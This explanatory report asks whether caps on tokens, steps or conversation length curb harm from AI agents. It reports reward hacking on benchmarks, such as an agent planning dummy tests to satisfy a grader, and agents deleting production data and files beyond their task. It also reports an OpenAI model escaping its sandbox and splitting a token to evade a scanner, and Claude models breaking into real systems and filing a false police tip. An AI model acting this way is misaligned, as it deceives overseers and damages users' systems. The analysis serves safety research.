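Zhao and colleagues also tracked the gap as agents kept searching for better solutions to the same task, which comes closer to testing a cap. More search did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

An earlier study by the same group, included as an appendix, shows a clearer trend. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 rounds trying to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents saw how fast each program ran in isolation, but the real aim was to train whole neural networks faster. The gap between the success rates on these two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds to 57.8 after 100.

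Stopping after 10 rounds would have avoided more than half of the final gap. It might have lost little genuine improvement, since the researchers suggest that most of it came early. This is the best evidence for a cap among these studies of cheating, although a gap of 26 points after only 10 rounds is still large.

### The relative cost of cheating

Whether a cap on length prevents cheating depends on how long cheating takes compared with honest work. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this on 20 much longer tasks, which they estimate would each take human experts 40 to 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many computers, in another programming language. They tested 13 combinations of models and agent software, and each combination attempted every task five times. The 1,300 runs used an average of 27.2 million tokens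 each. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than those in Thaman's tests.

Agents attempted an exploit in 13.8 percent of the runs and submitted one in 10.2 percent. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 exploits that the researchers identified, so none of them earned a reward. The true rates may be higher, since some exploits leave no trace. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26 percent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5 percent. Both models faced the same tasks and time limits, so length alone can't explain why agents cheat.

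The attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, though several still took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one run on the Kubernetes task, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for about 25 steps, decided that the honest task was infeasible, and planned a way around the grader. The grader required at least 3,000 passing tests, so the agent arranged to insert 3,005 dummy tests.

The other studies include similar cases in which the exploit was cheaper.

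| Task | Honest work | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding records in a large log (Thaman) | About 8 tool calls | 2 tool calls, to find and copy a file of answers |
| Writing a C compiler (Zhao and colleagues) | 7,900 lines, only partly working | 2,900 lines, a table of stored results |
| Long software projects (Desai and colleagues) | 1 unit of tokens | 0.05 to 0.45 units |

A tight token cap can therefore favour the exploit over the honest solution. Suppose honest work on a task takes 10 million tokens. At the ratios that Desai and colleagues measured, an exploit would take between 0.5 and 4.5 million. A cap of 5 million would rule out the honest solution but allow every exploit in that range, while a cap below 0.5 million would rule out both. No cap can allow the honest solution and exclude an exploit that uses fewer tokens. If developers trained agents under the 5-million-token cap, only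 cheating could earn the full reward.

The measured ratios include failed attempts. None of the exploits worked, and most of the honest attempts failed too, as no combination of model and software solved even 30 percent of the tasks. An exploit that got past the defences might take much more effort. Desai and colleagues designed their defences so that obvious shortcuts would take at least as much effort as the intended solution. Where an exploit takes more effort than honest work, a cap set between the two would block the exploit and still allow the honest work. Caps may therefore work better as an addition to secure grading than as a replacement for it.

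It is also uncertain how often a tight budget would make agents switch to cheating. Desai and colleagues did not tell their agents about the time limits. One of Thaman's agents, running DeepSeek-R1-Zero, invented its results and gave "time constraints" as a reason, but a single explanation is weak evidence. In the reasoning-effort experiment, models cheated a little less at low effort than at high effort, which is slight evidence against such an effect. However, that experiment limited only reasoning, and the models could still take as many actions as they needed to do the task honestly.

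### Token budgets and dangerous capabilities

The most direct evidence about caps comes from tests of models' abilities, not of whether they cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how well models can break into computer systems. Its study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) used results from 71 hacking exercises, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The ten models ranged from o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later. For all ten, the success rate was still rising at that limit.

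In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that, in tests with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget generally raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Each halving would then lower it by about that amount, so a tighter cap reduces the capability gradually. These results give no sign of a threshold below which the danger suddenly disappears.

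A cap on tokens affects the hardest tasks most. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget passed 10 million tokens. One exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million. AISI also estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. Raising the budget to 50 million increased that length to about 14 hours.

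McFadyen and colleagues recorded when each long run first succeeded and worked out which successes a lower limit would have cut off, rather than running separate trials at each limit. Each comparison therefore uses the same model, task and run, and changes only the cutoff. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends this kind of paired comparison. A real cap could reduce success by less than these figures suggest, because a model that knew about a lower limit might work more efficiently.

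*Beyond Success Rate* also offers some evidence that a token cap might restrict harmful work more than useful work. Larger token budgets raised success on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but brought no meaningful improvement on a defensive benchmark in which agents investigate attacks. The comparison covers only one benchmark of each kind, so the pattern may not hold more widely.

The effect of a cap on other useful work varies by task. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from 16,000 to 10 million improved scores on a set of difficult medical questions by only 0.3 points. A system that only answers such questions could therefore have a very tight cap and perform almost as well. But AISI found that performance on software-engineering tasks rose by about 25 percent between budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, so a cap low enough to block the hardest hacking tasks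 would also block some ordinary programming.

A fixed cap also becomes weaker as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the hacking exercises within their ability more consistently and with fewer tokens. A cap on each attempt does not limit the number of attempts, either. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time within the cap has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

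## Incidents in which a short sequence of actions did great damage

A token cap would have prevented AI agents from completing AISI's hardest hacking exercises. But outside the laboratory, agents have done serious damage with a single command. The harm that a cap on steps can prevent therefore depends on what one command can do in the agent's environment.

### PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car-rental firms, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The main accounts of what happened come from two of the companies involved. Crane, PocketOS's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* a few days later for Railway, the cloud provider that stored PocketOS's data.

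The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Crane describes three actions.

1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it was using did not fit.
2. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
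3. It used the token to send Railway a request to delete a storage volume. That volume held the production data, the live records that PocketOS's customers depend on.

The agent also needed the volume's identifier, which it may have had to look up, so it took at least three actions. The final request was one line of roughly 200 characters, and Crane says it took nine seconds.

That line did so much damage because of how Railway's service worked. The token gave access to everything in the account, not only to domains. Railway's software deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. This also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

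A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API, where the same deletion took effect at once and could not be undone. Both routes take only a few steps, so the number of steps doesn't explain why the API was so much more dangerous.

Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower kinds, including one limited to a single project or environment, but admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped, because if the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to that service could still have deleted its data. To prevent that, Railway would have had to limit tokens by type of operation, as Crane demands.

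Most of the damage was temporary. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of bookings made in the previous three months. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

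A cap on steps would have been a poor defence. A cap of two steps would have stopped the agent but also ruled out most useful work, including the typical honest run in Thaman's benchmark. A looser cap would have helped only if it happened to run out between the mismatch and the request.

A tight cap might even make this kind of mistake more likely, though nobody seems to have tested this. When Crane asked the agent why it had acted as it did, it wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what caused the action. But reading Railway's documentation or asking Crane would have taken extra steps, and an agent that is short of steps may skip them.

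A short planning horizon wouldn't have helped either. The deletion was meant to remove an immediate obstacle, and its worst effects came the next morning, when the customers arrived.

### A cleanup script

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post has since disappeared from Reddit, and the story depends on one person's account.

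The agent had 11 repair jobs to do on software that analyses historical data about stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that it was told to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like a folder but leads to files stored elsewhere, and these junctions led to the live files.

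The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the error to a cleanup script the agent had written. The deletions also destroyed the project's stored file history, which the developer could have used to restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* mentions that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

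Whether this was a short sequence depends on what counts as a step. Running the script was one action for the agent, but it made the computer delete about 540 files per second. A cap of 100 actions would have allowed the script to run. A cap of 8,000 deletions would have allowed the intended cleanup and limited the loss to 8,000 live files, about a sixth of the actual number. Whoever set that cap would have needed to know roughly how many files the job should delete.

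A cap that ended the session after ten jobs would have prevented the loss, but only because the dangerous job happened to come last.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes smaller incidents, some on websites run by US government agencies. In some cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

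One of these forms went to a police department. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 offered information about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Fortune reported in "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip" (October 2026) that the tip was marked as spam.

Submitting a form is a single action, like deleting a volume, but Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. A police department can ignore a tip, whereas Railway's software carried out any valid request immediately.

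Claude also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Those limits did not cap the number of steps, but an agent could also evade a step cap by handing the work to another program. The cleanup script had that effect by packing 55,550 deletions into one action, though it was not intended to evade a limit.

After these incidents, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The change restricts what each action can reach, no matter how many actions the model takes.

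### Failures without an optimizer

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost.

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated, blamed human error and found that no AI was involved. TV4 isn't a neutral party, but its finding is better evidence than an anonymous claim. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survives, so the production company can edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere from November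 to 2027.

Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), spread in January 2003 and was only 376 bytes long. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines. IT World Canada's *Slammer was fastest spreading worm yet* puts the number infected at about 75,000. At the initial rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that the worm spread too quickly for people to respond effectively.

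A fix for the flaw had been available for six months, but most operators had not installed it, as Bassill, in *SQL Slammer*, notes.

Slammer's code is about 3,000 bits long, much shorter than a program for perfect chess, so a cap on description length would not have excluded it. The worm also didn't plan, so a cap on the planning horizon would not have restricted it.

A cap on the number of actions could have stopped Slammer, because the program was short but performed a huge number of actions. Each infected machine sent copies to addresses picked at random from about 4.3 billion, so it needed about 57,000 attempts on average to reach one of the 75,000 vulnerable machines. If networks had stopped each infected machine after 50,000 attempts, each would have infected fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak would have died out.

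On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. The damage was widespread because the company could deliver a file to millions of machines almost at once. If it had sent the update to 1 percent of those machines first and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed.

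### Harm that took a long effort

Some harm does require many steps. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign that it believed was run by operators linked to China. TheBlaze's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack* describes how the operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. They used Claude to carry out attacks as well as to give advice.

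The campaign had about thirty targets, and the intrusions had several stages, from looking for weak points to copying data. A cap on the total number of actions would have slowed it, but a cap on each task would have done less because the operators had already split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed another long case, which involved no attacker. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* puts the runs at 10 to 34 hours of active work.

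In assessing these incidents, Anthropic wrote that the models kept trying throughout to solve the exercises they had been given, although in some cases they tried to stop the task. An eight-hour limit would have cut all of these runs short, but some of the intrusions may have begun before then. The limit would also have kept the testers from learning what the models can do with more time, and AISI found that they can do a great deal.

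### What the surroundings supply

The table compares all these cases.

| Case | Decisive act | Steps before it | What the surroundings supplied | Would a cap on steps have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, 2026 | One request of about 200 characters | At least two | A token with full access, immediate deletion, backups on the same volume | Only a cap too tight for useful work |
| Project files, 2026 | One run of a script | Ten finished jobs, then writing the script | Links to live files, no remote backup | No, unless it counted each deletion |
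| Police tip, 2026 | One form | Filling in the form | A form open to anyone, but a recipient that could ignore it | No |
| Television season, 2026 | A person's mistake | Unknown | A backup that failed | No, since TV4 found that no AI was involved |
| Slammer, 2003 | A 376-byte program | None | About 75,000 machines without the fix | Yes, if networks had limited each machine's attempts |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One faulty update | Routine preparation | Rapid delivery to millions of machines | No, unless it limited how many machines received the update |
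| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Many actions in several stages | Many | Weak points in the targets' systems | Partly, but the operators used short tasks |
| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Many actions over 10 to 34 hours | Many | An open internet connection | Possibly, with a limit below 10 hours |

When a short sequence of actions did great damage, the damage depended mostly on conditions already in place. The request to Railway would have done nothing without a valid token, and Slammer would have infected no computers if every operator had installed the patch.

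People create powerful tokens, links between folders and automatic update systems to save work, but these can also shorten harmful sequences of actions. The token in PocketOS's files worked like the tool that cut the seize-control plan to a single step, and Crane did not know the token could delete data. To set a cap below the length of the shortest harmful plan, a designer would need to know what every token and program within the agent's reach can do.

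Long attacks also depend on their surroundings. The espionage campaign, for example, needed weak points that other people had left open. But an attacker who starts with little access has to find several weak points and use each one to reach the next, which takes more steps and gives defenders more chances to notice. A cap on steps is therefore likely to help more when the agent starts with little access and finds no powerful access tokens nearby.

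### Limits of case reports

These incidents show that a few steps can do serious damage, but not how often this happens. Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks AI systems carried out in those months. An increase in the count could mean that agents behave worse or only that more people use them.

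Anthropic's search for break-ins during its tests is a rare case in which a rate can be calculated, but the rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and missed one of the four incidents. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 35,000, while four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The first rate is more relevant to tests in which Claude could reach the internet, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably involved no comparable opportunity for a break-in.

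News coverage favours dramatic cases and early versions of events. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) appeared before Railway recovered the data and described the database as irretrievably destroyed. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery. Anyone who counts incidents from such entries will overstate the lasting damage. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) reports that Claude Code destroyed a website's live systems and a database holding years of course data. The accidental deletion of a database is less likely to make the news when a person does it.

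Most of the short cases also involve errors. The PocketOS agent was trying to fix a login problem, and the cleanup script was supposed to prepare a test. Shah and colleagues call such cases "mistakes", and neither agent needed a harmful goal to cause damage. These cases are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system trying to take control of people would need a long plan, as Bengio and colleagues expect. Such a system might deliberately look for powerful tokens, whereas the PocketOS agent found one while trying to get past an obstacle.

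Case reports also tend to omit the times a cap prevented harm. If an agent runs out of steps just before a harmful command, its user sees an unfinished task and may never learn what the next command was going to be. To find out, developers would have to let copies of the halted agents continue in a sealed test environment and record what they do.

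## Length limits in products and proposed rules

In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with the chatbot in its Bing search engine, which ran on a model from OpenAI, and users quickly noticed what they had lost.

### Five turns with Bing

Soon after the public preview began, users were posting strange and hostile replies from Bing's chatbot. *Bing Unbound* collects several, including one in which the chatbot boasted that it could bypass people's security and privacy without their noticing, and another in which it told a married New York Times reporter that he loved it and not his wife. Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, linked the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which Bing could repeat itself or users could provoke it into an unintended tone.

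On 17 February 2023, Microsoft capped Bing chat conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said it added the cap because very long sessions confuse the underlying model. It didn't suggest that Bing was planning anything.

Microsoft began relaxing the cap the following week.

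| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later | 15 | 150 |

The second row comes from Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, the next two from Neowin (2023), and the last from Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

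Microsoft's data suggested that the five-turn cap would disrupt few conversations. The vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages are 25 turns, so the 1 percent figure excludes conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the cap would also cut short. Within days, Microsoft acknowledged that many users had asked for longer chats to return.

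The cap seems to have been a stopgap. By the time Microsoft raised it to 15 turns, it allowed sessions as long as those in which the trouble had first appeared. Microsoft's vice-president Yusuf Mehdi said the company had raised it to 10 turns because of steady progress on quality. The company had also updated the service several times by the day it introduced the cap, according to Fortune (2023), so it is hard to tell how much the cap itself improved Bing's replies. The cap could do little about some other errors that Fortune lists, such as getting the current year wrong, because a single question can produce them.

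### Safeguards in long conversations

Two years later, OpenAI reported in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but give an unsafe answer after many more messages. OpenAI responded by working on the safeguards. It did not announce a cap on conversation length, although ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions.

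Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models were over 95 percent reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The estimate and the test are both OpenAI's own, but the result suggests that training can fix much of the weakness without a length cap.

Ending a conversation can also remove information that a safeguard needs. A user might show signs of harmful intent in one chat and make a related request in another, where it looks innocent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short safety notes that carry such warnings from one chat to the next for a limited time. With these notes and further training, safe responses across several chats improved by 52 percent in cases of possible harm to others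 and by 39 percent in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't calculate how often the safeguards still fail. The improvements still show a drawback of Microsoft's cap, which erased the conversation after every fifth turn.

### Limits in agent tools

Makers of agent tools offer caps, but usually let developers choose the numbers. Claude Code has settings that stop an unattended run after a certain number of turns or dollars. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents ends a run with an error when it exceeds a maximum number of turns. A dollar limit controls spending, while a turn limit can also serve as a safeguard. Anthropic's guide *Building Effective Agents* (2024) mentions a maximum number of iterations as a way to keep control of an agent, and warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound. Tools can also limit how long a single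 command runs, but a two-minute limit would have let the cleanup script finish its 103-second deletion.

OpenAI had a strong reason to consider a cap in 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model often kept trying when restrictions blocked it, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. In one test, it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results on a public website, although it had been told to share them only on Slack. In another, it split a login token into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

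A one-hour cap might have prevented the first incident, but it would also have ruled out the long tasks the model was built for. OpenAI instead paused access and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

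OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. One missed action was a single command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it took effect.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

The strictest legal proposal, published by Michael Cohen and colleagues in *Science* in 2024, would ban sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them. They define such an agent as an algorithm that is designed to produce plans and prefers the plans it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen gave reinforcement learning agents with long horizons as the central example.

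They favour a ban because they doubt that anyone can test these agents safely. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, testers would have to give it a real opportunity to escape, and it might succeed. Testers could offer a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until its release. Cohen expects such tests to work for a while, perhaps for years and through hundreds of papers, and then to fail with the first agent that recognises them.

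OpenAI's experience with its long-running model partly supports this. The company's existing tests had missed the failures, which appeared only when staff used the model. But the model described its attempt to get around the scanner, both to the user and in its reasoning, so people could discover and correct the problem. Cohen worries about agents that would conceal such an attempt.

The definition does not specify how long a "long" horizon is, and it may miss some agents that matter. As the doubling example showed, an agent that plans only three steps ahead but replans at every step can complete a much longer investment without ever comparing plans over a long horizon. The definition also covers agents that would be harmless. Cohen concedes that some long-term planning agents would be "not only benign but magnificent", but says nobody yet knows how to build them or recognise them in advance.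 He accepts that a ban would therefore stop some safe systems, and would relax it as the science improves.

Regulators would also need a way to decide which agents are "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating how much computation it takes to train a system that has them. He admits this is crude. In the interview, his guesses for a safe limit ranged between 10 to the "20 something" and 10 to the "30 something" operations. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people.

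Cohen has also designed an agent with a short horizon, called Boxed Myopic AI. It talks with a person in a sealed room and aims only to maximize the reward it receives before the door opens. Pressing the button to leave ends the episode before the door opens, so nothing that happens outside can affect that reward. The agent may understand its effects on the wider world, but it has no incentive to bring them about. Cohen thinks people could build it, though the sealed room would make it inconvenient for many commercial uses.

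He complains that academics rarely engage with the argument for a ban. According to him, they tend to dismiss it as speculation or say other risks concern them more, without identifying a faulty premise.

### Counting computation or counting actions

Osogami shares the proposal's aim but argues that training computation is a poor way to identify dangerous agents. Much of an agent's ability to plan can come from computation after training, for example when it searches through possible actions before choosing one. That later computation is also difficult to measure, because several copies can search in parallel and one agent can store a result for another to reuse. An agent can also retrain itself to do in one step what once took many.

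Osogami therefore proposes that regulators limit the number of actions an agent takes by itself. Developers would submit a list of permitted actions, a maximum sequence length and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. In the simplest version, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 actions carry very low risk. If gathering the evidence for each additional action took only a week, going from 10 actions to 1,000 would take 19 years. Osogami writes that this slow growth in autonomy is intentional.

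This rule assumes that one more action adds little risk, but at PocketOS one more action deleted the company's live data. Osogami also has no solution for separate agents that contribute to the same outcome without coordinating, since each could stay within its own limit.

Existing European rules rely on assessment instead of a cap on planning. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and gives its provider extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. In 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice on meeting these duties. The code sets no maximum planning horizon, but it lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that can contribute to systemic risk, so providers who follow it have to consider such planning when they assess a model.

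### Bounding several capabilities at once

A cap on length does not limit an agent's other abilities. *Bounded AI might be viable*, which Mateusz wrote in early 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, instead proposes giving each system the abilities its job requires and withholding those that would make it dangerous. A laboratory assistant, for example, could search the literature and design drug tests, but would understand little about human psychology and could not copy itself to another computer. Designers would also limit the system's effects inside and outside its field of work, and make sure people could interrupt it in time.

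This depends on whether developers can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. As evidence, Mateusz cites the uneven skills of the models of the time. OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level science questions but could not play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, brought large benefits without any prospect of taking control. AlphaFold is the stronger example because its abilities are narrow, whereas a general model's skills may become less uneven with more training. OpenAI's long-running model was also general-purpose, and it disproved a conjecture and broke out of a sandbox.

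Useful abilities look hardest to separate from dangerous ones in software engineering. Mateusz would want a programming agent that can't deliberately introduce security flaws, but a programmer who knows how to prevent a flaw usually also knows how to create one. Mateusz calls such fields high-risk and excludes fields that people understand too poorly to set reliable bounds, such as automated AI safety research as a whole. Mateusz also acknowledges that a very capable system might reason in ways people can't see, and that there may be no range of abilities that is both safe and useful enough.

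A reader objected that bounded systems would not stop other developers from building unbounded ones, and that a world reasonable enough to settle for bounded systems would not be rushing ahead. Mateusz replied that how people see the risks and benefits depends partly on which kinds of AI are already available, so useful bounded systems might change their view. The reader also doubted that anyone yet knows how to build a system that reasons very well in one field but badly about taking over the world.

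### The current cost of a cap

How much work a cap prevents depends on how much agents could do without it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures what agents can do with a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

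Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put this figure at about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

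Suppose a rule limited agents to tasks that take a person one 8-hour day. That is a fifth of a 40-hour week, a difference equal to about eight months of progress at the current rate. If the trend continued for another year, agents without the limit could complete tasks that take a person about 400 hours, 50 times the limit.

These figures are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at one working week could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and the one-day limit would set progress back by about 4 to 13 months.

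Time horizons measure human working time, so they don't translate directly into a cap on an agent's steps or tokens. AISI's hacking tests provide one rough conversion. Cutting the token budget to a twentieth reduced the length of the tasks that the best models could reliably complete to about a seventh.

How much usefulness a cap sacrifices also depends on the kind of work. Faisal reports that no model met the required standard on work that depends on judgement, so for now a cap sacrifices less there than on long tasks whose answers people can check.
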